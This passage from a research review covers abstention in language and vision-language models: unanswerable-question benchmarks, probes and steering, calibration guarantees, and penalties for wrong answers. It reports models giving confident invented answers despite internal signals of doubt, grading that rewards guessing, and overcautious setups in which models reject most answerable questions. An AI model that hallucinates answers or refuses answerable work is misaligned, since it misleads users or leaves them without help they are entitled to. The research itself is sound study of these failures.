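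The two parts make questions unanswerable in different ways. For an exam question, a language model first judges how much the answer depends on the image. If it depends heavily, software crops, masks, blurs or darkens the image. Otherwise a language model rewrites the question, for example so that it refers to an object that isn't there or allows two conventions that give different results. For documents, simple rules sort the questions into types such as counting or comparing, and the type determines how software disrupts the evidence. The software might hide the relevant pages, alter numbers in a table, add a note that contradicts the document, or change the question to ask about a year that the document doesn't cover.

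Two vision-language models then checked each altered question, and the researchers accepted it automatically if both judged it unanswerable. Three annotators confirmed about 98% of a sample of the accepted questions. The check favours questions whose flaw a model can spot when asked to look for it.

Madhusudhan and colleagues report two main rates:

answerable accuracy = right answers / all answerable questions

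unanswerable accuracy = abstentions on unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions

Abstaining on an answerable question lowers the first rate as much as answering it wrongly does. For the exam questions, the table gives the first rate and then the second.

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen 2.5-32B-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 60.7% / 1.2% | 68.3% / 4.9% | 50.0% / 4.0% |
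| Warning about wrong answers | 59.7% / 41.7% | 61.8% / 37.2% | 47.3% / 18.2% |
| Evidence check before answering | 64.3% / 62.8% | – | – |
| Verifier, one pass | 38.2% / 82.9% | 53.6% / 61.7% | 36.0% / 56.2% |

The standard prompt has no mention of abstaining, and the models hardly ever abstained when given it. With the warning prompt, the model is told that its mistakes will get the user fined and imprisoned, and that it should say "I Don't Know" if unsure. Claude then abstained about 35 times as often on unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell by one point.

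The verifier is a second call to the same model, which reads the question and the proposed answer and either approves the answer or replaces it with an abstention. With the verifier, Claude abstained on most unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell by more than a third. Without the verifier, Claude answered all 300 answerable questions and got 118 wrong. The published rates imply that the verifier replaced about 150 of these answers with abstentions, of which about 83 had been wrong and 67 right. Over all 553 questions, coverage fell from above 99% to 35%, and selective risk fell from 67% to 40%.

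MM-AQA's measures give the verifier no credit for rejecting the 83 errors and count these abstentions as overcaution. But the verifier's prompt tells it to abstain both when the evidence is insufficient and when an answer is wrong and badly reasoned, so rejecting likely errors is part of its task.

The evidence check did better on these questions. It is a single prompt that makes the model list what evidence is present and what is missing before it decides whether to answer. On the documents, however, it lowered Claude's accuracy on answerable questions from 67.3% under the standard prompt to 46.4%. With the warning, Claude's accuracy on these questions was 64.6%, and it abstained on 71.2% of the unanswerable ones. No set-up was best on both parts.

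Madhusudhan and colleagues summarise each system with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that abstains at random. Let R be the number of right answers, W wrong answers to answerable questions, D answerable questions declined, C correct abstentions and H answers to unanswerable questions. Then

MCC = (R·C − (W + H)·D) / √((R + W + H)·(R + D)·(C + W + H)·(C + D)).

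Because W appears beside H, the measure mixes judgment of answerability with skill at the exam. If Claude kept its 60.7% accuracy and judged answerability perfectly, its MCC on the exam questions would be only 0.64. The best system averaged 0.34 over the two parts, compared with an estimated 0.83 for a human expert. No people took the test, so the human figure was extrapolated from other benchmarks. Part of the gap comes from ordinary errors on answerable questions.

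How often Claude declined depended heavily on the kind of damage. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude declined 78.5% of the exam questions that a rewrite had made impossible, but only 26.2% of those with a cropped or masked image. On documents, it declined 86.4% of questions whose evidence was missing and 37.6% of those where a note contradicted the document. Labelling the contradicted questions unanswerable is debatable, because the original evidence is still there and a careful reader might reasonably trust the document over the note.

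### Newer models and undamaged photographs

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025. He and Chen tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on their own benchmark, VAD-R. Its photographs are unedited, and its questions are unanswerable because the relevant thing is hidden, illegible, absent, outside the frame or too small, or because the answer requires outside knowledge.

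He and Chen gave each model the same questions in two ways. In the direct mode, the model received only the image and the question. In the judgement mode, the prompt asked whether a viewer could reliably answer the question from the image, and the model had to reply yes or no.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, direct | Judged unanswerable when asked | Answerable questions accepted when asked |
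|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| Average of eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| Average of three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 68.4% |

The second column covers only unanswerable questions. The models accepted nearly every answerable question in the direct mode but rejected many of them in the judgement mode. The closed models averaged 68.4%, with large differences between them. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answerable questions unanswerable, so its 98.7% in the second column partly reflects indiscriminate rejection. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted about one in ten unanswerable questions and wrongly rejected about one in ten answerable ones.

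The newer models did not abstain much more often than older ones when used directly. But the newer models tested were lighter versions in their families, so these results don't show how the largest models of late 2026 behave.

The test set has only 150 unanswerable questions, so a rate of 11.4% for a single model has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. In the text and symbols category, which has 21 unanswerable questions, one reply changes the result by almost five points.

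Models also did most of the work of building and grading the test. One Qwen model wrote the questions. He and Chen then used a probe to remove those whose wording gave away the answer, which left 4,066 unanswerable candidates. Qwen3.6-27B checked these against the images, and only 926 passed. A human expert agreed with 93 of 100 sampled annotations. Qwen3.6-27B, which was one of the models tested, also decided whether each direct reply counted as an abstention. Its 96.7% in the judgement mode therefore partly reflects the selection, because it had already judged the same questions unanswerable with the help of a written explanation. The selection can't explain why it declined to answer so few of them in the direct mode.

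### Pairs of physics videos

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of test items made with a physics simulator. Only one item in each pair has a definite answer. In the other, a wall might hide the outcome of a collision between balls, or the video might end before a tumbling die comes to rest. For comparison, half of the pairs keep the same video and change the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear.

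They score a model with

PECS = accuracy × max(0, A − F),

where accuracy is the share of answerable items it gets right, A is the share of unanswerable items it declines and F is the share of answerable items it declines. As with a paired score, always declining and never declining both give zero.

This score can fall when a model becomes more cautious in a useful way. Suppose a model gets 60% of the answerable items right, declines none of them, and declines half of the unanswerable ones. Its PECS is 0.30. If it then declines half of the answerable items it used to get wrong, its user sees fewer errors, but F rises to 20% and PECS falls to 0.18.

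When the prompt did not mention abstaining, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best PECS of the 16 models, at 0.292. GPT-5 Pro declined 18% of unanswerable items and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 30%, less than the 35% its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined. With an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5 Pro declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 83%, though the latter then also declined 4.2% of answerable items. The instruction did far less harm here than the yes-or-no question did on VAD-R.

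Models declined faulty questions more often than questions that lacked visual evidence. Under the standard prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 54.6% of the faulty questions about chaotic scenes, such as falling balls and dice, but only 6.5% of the questions about videos of such scenes that ended too soon. When a wall hid the outcome, the difference was much smaller, at 17.0% for the faulty questions and 11.0% for the hidden outcomes. Some answers about the cut-off videos may be reasonable, because a person who asks where a ball will land may want a best guess.

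Step-by-step reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain more often, but Qwen3-VL declined fewer of the faulty questions about chaotic scenes with reasoning (71.7%) than without it (82.3%). Pramono and colleagues examined wrong answers from the reasoning version and found that in about a quarter of them, the model had written down doubts before giving a confident answer.

### Is answerability already inside the model?

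Both teams argue that models encode whether a question is answerable but don't use that information when they reply. Their main evidence comes from hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes as it processes a prompt.

He and Chen averaged the hidden states for answerable training questions, did the same for unanswerable ones, and took the difference between the averages as a direction d of length 1. A new question with hidden state h then gets the score

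z = (h − c)·d / σ,

where c is the midpoint between the two averages and σ is the spread of the training scores. They took h just before the model wrote its first word. They also tried a crossed version, with the direction from the judgement mode and the hidden states from the direct mode. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its AUROC was 94.0% at one of the later layers. The information that separates answerable from unanswerable VAD-R questions is therefore present even in the direct mode, where this model declined only 18.5% of the unanswerable test questions.

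A probe shows that information is available, but not that the model uses it. He and Chen's experiments test whether it does. They trained the 3B model to make its direct-mode score match its score from the judgement mode. The model then decided correctly whether to answer or abstain in 77.3% of cases, compared with 76.7% after the same training without the matching. If this direction controlled abstention, the gain would probably have been larger. Their explanation is that the matching affects the choice of words only indirectly.

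Their method, Rep2Act, works on the decision itself. The model must write one of two letters, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before the rest of its reply. The probability of A is

P = α·P_H + (1 − α)·P_V,

where P_H comes from a small classifier that reads the hidden states, P_V comes from the model's own scores for the two letters, and α sets the balance. The model answers if P is at least 0.5. Further training terms widen the gap between the scores of the two letters and make the rest of the reply agree with the decision. The free-text model now has a confidence score and a threshold again, much like the systems in the older literature.

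On VAD-R, Rep2Act raised the 3B model's rate of correct decisions from 56.7% to 86.3%. Ordinary training on short answers with reasoning reached 77.3%, so about two thirds of the gain was possible without Rep2Act.

The gains mostly disappeared on other benchmarks, so Rep2Act did not learn a general way to judge answerability from VAD-R's hidden states. The 3B model's answerability decisions were 54.2% accurate on TUBench, where answering everything would give 51.1%, and 55.4% accurate on UNK-VQA, where declining everything would give 53.8%. He and Chen emphasise that Rep2Act's F-measure on TUBench, 53.3%, is slightly above GPT-4o's 52.2%, but it is below the figure of about 65% that declaring every question unanswerable would give.

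Pramono and colleagues trained probes on one kind of unanswerable item and tested them on another. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe trained on hidden outcomes detected faulty questions about chaotic scenes with an AUROC of 91%. A probe trained on those faulty questions reached only 57% on faulty questions about rigid objects. For each pair of training and test kinds, they used the test labels to choose the best layer, so all these values are optimistic. The probes transferred about as well when they kept only the unanswerable items that the model had answered, so the probes weren't simply detecting that the model was about to abstain.

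They then tried steering, which changes a model's hidden states during generation. At one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, they added a direction that separated unanswerable from answerable items. This raised abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54% with a prompt that allowed "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% with the standard prompt. Subtracting the direction on unanswerable items made the model abstain less under both prompts.

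This is stronger evidence than a probe, because it shows that the direction can affect what the model writes. But adding the direction made the model decline answerable questions, which doesn't show that the model would use the signal to decline the right ones. It also had almost no effect under the standard prompt, where the original failure occurs. Pramono and colleagues suggest that the prompt acts as a gate on the output. The gate was weaker in Gemma, a second family of models, and absent in LLaVA, a third.

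Hasanov and colleagues steered a LLaVA model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features more active when the model correctly chose "Unanswerable" than when it correctly answered. During each test question, they strengthened three of these abstention features and weakened three associated with answering. The change was larger when the abstention features were already active, which limits needless refusals.

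On UNK-VQA, this balanced answering and abstaining better than confidence thresholds did. On MM-UPD, it helped most with incompatible images and incompatible answers. It helped less when the right option was absent, even though the examples used to find the features included that kind of problem. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no universal signal governs abstention. They took the abstention features only from cases where the model had abstained correctly, so the features may reflect a tendency to write "Unanswerable" more than internal detection of missing evidence.

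### A misplaced threshold, or something the model can't see

Madhusudhan and colleagues attribute the failure to miscalibration. They found that up to three rounds of discussion between the model and its verifier worked no better than one, and they infer that the failure doesn't come from a lack of deeper reasoning.

Part of this disagreement is over terminology. In the direct mode, Qwen3.6-27B declined 23.3% of VAD-R's unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. In the judgement mode, it declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions and 14.0% of the answerable ones. Both results could come from one internal score, with a very strict threshold for abstaining in the direct mode and a looser one in the judgement mode. If so, an encoded signal that the model fails to act on is the same thing as a good confidence score with a badly placed threshold.

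The confidence score itself seems weak on MM-AQA's exam questions, a problem that moving the threshold can't fix. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and every rating below 5 counted as an abstention, it declined 59% of the unanswerable questions but also about a third of the answerable ones.

Some failures look more like failures of perception. When Pramono and colleagues sorted the unsupported answers of six models by type, 87% to 99% contained invented observations, such as an event that the video didn't show. On VAD-R's unanswerable counting questions, asking Qwen2.5-VL-3B about answerability raised its abstentions from 0% to 43%, so it still missed the problem more than half the time when prompted to look for it. On the same questions, GPT-5.4-mini's abstentions rose from 2% to 100%, so poor perception doesn't easily explain why it had rarely abstained before.

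## Confidence, guarantees and penalties for free-text answers, 2022 to 2026

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, much like a classifier with a very long list of classes. It does not give a probability that the finished answer is right. A reject option needs that probability, or at least a score that ranks answers by how likely they are to be right.

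### Scores for a sentence

Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives a confidence score with no extra computation, but many services don't provide these probabilities, and longer answers tend to score lower. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, while two tokens with 0.7 each give 0.49, although each is less probable. The geometric mean removes this effect and gives 0.9 and 0.7. Neither score accounts for synonyms, which split the probability between them, as they do with MaxProb.

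Repeated sampling can measure a model's uncertainty without counting synonyms as disagreement. The user asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and a second model groups the replies by meaning. Suppose four replies say "sunny", three "clear skies", two "nice weather" and one "overcast". Their entropy is 1.85 bits when they are grouped by wording, but only 0.47 bits when they are grouped by meaning, because nine of the ten then fall into one group. Researchers call the second figure semantic entropy. It can be calculated from the text alone, but the model has to generate ten answers instead of one, and the replies have to be compared.

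Sampling measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement would have shown that the model was guessing. But when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The right answer is 1, so at least five replies gave the same wrong number.

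In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a form of the idea that takes little compute on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. The table gives shares of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

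| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For Gemini, the check removed 19 points of errors and 10 points of right answers, so it is worth using if the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a right answer. For GPT-5, the penalty needs to be more than about a quarter of the credit.

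A model can also estimate whether its own answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues proposed a score called P(True) in 2022. A new prompt gives the model the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "true". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked this question twice with the options in opposite orders and averaged the two probabilities. This takes two short calls and access to token probabilities.

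Raw P(True) is not a reliable probability. In Moon's tests of 12 versions of small open models, answering whenever raw P(True) exceeded 75% scored worse than never answering. The remedy was to fit a rising curve that converts P(True) into the observed frequency of right answers. For one model, fitting the curve to 200 labelled questions was enough to beat never answering, but fitting it to 100 was not.

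The last option, which works with any service, is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead used ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Stated confidence tends to be too high, and in Moon's models it was close to the maximum for most answers. On the image questions of MM-AQA, Claude's ratings from 1 to 5 only weakly separated answerable from unanswerable questions.

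*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models to state their confidence more accurately. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that value and the stated confidence q. If the answer is right with probability p, the best q is p. The expected deduction is then p(1 − p), and the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so a model can't do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence to avoid the deduction.

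Training a model to state its confidence doesn't always work. When Moon used ordinary fine-tuning to teach the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 to state its recalibrated P(True), two of the three trained copies stated 29% for nearly every answer. Their confidence was closer to the truth on average, but it couldn't be used to rank answers because it was nearly always the same.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out questions

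Any of these scores can go through the same certification as a classifier's confidence. A long description of an image may contain both true and false statements, however, so some researchers certify single claims instead of whole replies. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes the procedure for vision-language models:

1. Split the model's replies about a set of held-out images into short claims, and label each claim as supported by its image or not.
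2. Give every claim a score for how well the image seems to support it.
3. Fix a list of candidate thresholds without looking at these scores.
4. For each threshold, compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the claims that pass.
5. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is at or below the target. If there is none, abstain.

The bound has to account for the number of thresholds tried, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's binomial guarantee does. Without this correction, the method keeps more claims, but its bound is not guaranteed to hold. The calculation also treats claims as interchangeable draws, which is doubtful when several come from one image. For example, a model that mistakes a fox for a dog may also make false claims about its breed, collar and owner.

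Conformal risk control gives a different kind of guarantee. It limits the average loss on the next question, where the average also runs over the random choice of held-out questions. For losses between 0 and 1, the designer picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

(total loss on n held-out questions + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next question. The proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. Selective risk can rise, as it did from 14% to 25% in the table of ten images. Wrong answers as a share of all questions meet the requirement, but limiting that share to α doesn't limit selective risk to α. With 1,000 held-out questions and α = 10%, the rule allows 99 wrong answers. If the system answers only 400 of them, about a quarter of its answers can be wrong.

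*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) lists methods that control the error rate among the answers themselves. One, called COIN, uses upper confidence bounds. Another, LEC, rewrites the requirement as

expected wrong answers − α × expected answers ≤ 0,

which turns a ratio into a difference of two averages. With α = 10%, a system that answers 400 questions may then get 40 wrong. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) adds a middle course, in which a language or vision-language model may reply with a set of plausible answers instead of a single answer or an abstention.

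*IntroConformal* (2026) applied conformal risk control to several vision-language models, using scores from the model itself instead of an outside verifier. It tested each threshold at a level of 10% but guaranteed a level of 17.0%, probably because searching over thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance. The error rate on the test sets stayed below 17.0% for every task and model. Of the two scores it proposed, one often had an error rate far below the limit and abstained a lot, while the other met the limit with much less abstention.

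### When the questions change

All of these guarantees assume that the held-out questions and the later ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of the answers it gives about street photographs, and users start asking about charts, where it is wrong in 40% of the answers it gives. Once charts account for a fifth of its answers, its overall error rate is 16%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) adds that even without such a change, a conformal guarantee holds only on average and doesn't show whether a particular answer is reliable.

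Moon measured the effect for text on TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers popular and obscure subjects in equal numbers. Each model answered only if its recalibrated P(True) exceeded 75%. When the labels for the recalibration came from the same mixture as the test questions, the models answered 17% of them and got 82% of those right. When he recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, they answered 29% and scored worse than if they had answered none, so fewer than 75% of their answers were right. When he recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the threshold was too strict.

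Once a third of the image questions came from AdVQA, OFA-Large also did worse than it would have by never answering. Resetting the threshold using labels from the new questions would fix the problem in both cases, but someone first has to notice that the questions have changed.

### Points off for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues, a team mostly at OpenAI, trace confident falsehoods, often called hallucinations, to two stages of a model's development. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Mix true statements with random false ones, half and half, and call a statement valid if the model gives it more than 1/E of its probability, where E is the number of possible false statements. Each false one that passes has more than 1/E of the model's output but only 1/(2E) of the test. The model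 therefore produces such errors at least twice as often as the test counts them. A fuller version of the argument, which also covers true statements that fail the test, gives

error rate in writing ≥ about 2 × error rate in recognising.

Nobody can tell which of 365 dates is a stranger's birthday, so a model whose probabilities match its training text must sometimes invent one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to the model immediately after pretraining, and later training can teach it to abstain.

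The reject option matters in the second stage. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers who choose between models by such scores will favour the ones that guess.

They propose to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. A model that is right with probability p expects

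p − c(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero when p(1 + c) > c, or

p > c/(1 + c).

For the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds t, c/(1 + c) must equal t, so c = t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 99.0% |

This is Chow's rule with different losses. His threshold was (w_m − w_r)/(w_m − w_c). With losses of −1 for a correct reading, 0 for a rejection and c for a misreading, it becomes c/(1 + c). The penalties of 1, 10 and 100 in Effective Reliability therefore correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, 90.9% and 99.0%, if its partial credit is ignored. The 2025 version of the proposal mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

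These scores can be put on different scales without changing when the model should answer. Kalai and colleagues mostly tell the model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and abstaining t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected gain from answering is p − t, where p is the probability that the answer is right.

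Examiners have long deducted points for errors, so the new part of the proposal is telling the model the penalty. On SimpleQA, stating a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The consistency check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, but with the rule stated it improved every model's score at every penalty. It helped even at a penalty of zero, because the model used its two answers to pick the better one instead of abstaining.

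Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one measures behaviour under unusual conditions. They also note that right, wrong and abstain are crude categories, with no place for "I would guess". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points to a deeper limit: the rule provides an incentive but doesn't give the model knowledge of its own chance of being right. A model that assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right half the time will follow the rule and still lose points.

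Training with a fixed penalty also limits a model to one confidence threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes. For example, the training method TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, so it suits a user who wants an answer only when the model is at least 50% confident. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

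The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

Other results are less encouraging. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) stated the penalty in the prompt and asked for a numeric confidence. According to Moon's summary, the penalty hardly changed how often the models abstained, but applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved the score. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models about penalties of up to 100 points, and they adjusted only partly. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is about 99% confident.

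Such prompts often change the size of the threshold and the way they mention abstaining at the same time. Moon separated the two, using 500 questions and 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the models' average abstention rate. The prompt for the second row adds the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
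|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and rule | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a much larger effect than the threshold, which had almost none. The 91% alone therefore doesn't show that the models were following the rule. In the first row, they abstained slightly less as the threshold rose, which would not happen under any consistent policy with fixed beliefs.

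One possible explanation is that the models had no reliable estimate of how likely their answers were to be correct, so Moon supplied one. Each prompt gave a model its own answer, stated a probability that it was correct, such as 80%, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, a model that followed the rule perfectly would answer when the threshold was 50% and abstain when it was 90%. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the threshold still barely changed how often they abstained on real questions.

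Training OLMo 3 on two thresholds, 50% and 90%, didn't teach it the rule either. It then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an easier, unseen threshold of 30%. At 75% it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question. Training on four thresholds helped the model answer less as the threshold rose, but the same instruction still reversed this effect. Moon worked alone with fairly small models and text questions, so his results may not hold for the largest models.

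The design of a test can also make a sensible guess look like a failure to follow instructions. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the right option from multiple-choice questions and offered 4 points for a correct answer, with penalties of 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. For a penalty of c, the break-even confidence is c/(4 + c), which is 11%, 20% or 33%. A model that hasn't noticed the missing option may have good reason to guess under those penalties. An explicit instruction to abstain changed behaviour more than the size of the penalty did, as in Moon's experiment.

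### AbstentionBench

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often rewards a model only when its final answer is correct, which amounts to a penalty of zero for wrong answers. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, measured how such training affects abstention on text questions. They combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. Others lack a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when the question asks how much of a drug to give it and the dose is per kilogram. The researchers made maths problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

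The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. This share ranged from almost 100% on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size had almost no effect on the average, which was similar for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, though larger models usually do better on ordinary tests.

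Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made abstention worse, by 24% on average. They compared each of two reasoning models with the model it was trained from, so the architecture and pretraining were the same within each pair. Abstention declined even in maths and science, which the training was meant to improve. When they raised one model's reasoning budget to as much as 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed flat or fell. The models' reasoning often included doubts that were followed by a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem can't be solved but don't abstain, much as He and Chen found with photographs.

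This fits the account of Kalai and colleagues, but two pairs of models are a small sample, and varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The grader, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, which is accurate enough to detect only large differences. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many needless abstentions.

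### Public tests that deduct for errors

The company Artificial Analysis runs a public test that deducts points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, and abstaining leaves the score unchanged, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%.

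When the test launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led Artificial Analysis's ranking with 33, and GPT-6 Astra then overtook it with 44. Artificial Analysis's newest ranking uses a revised version of the test, and its leading scores are 46 or more.

The most accurate model doesn't always have the lowest hallucination rate. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Grok 4 was the most accurate model, while Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. On the newest ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The hallucination rate is hard to interpret alone. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, once had the lowest rate, at 1%, probably because it declined to answer most questions.

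A score of 44 is also less reassuring than the rise from 4.8 suggests. When Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, its accuracy was 67%, so it must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and left only about 9% unanswered. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the same replies would have scored about −5.
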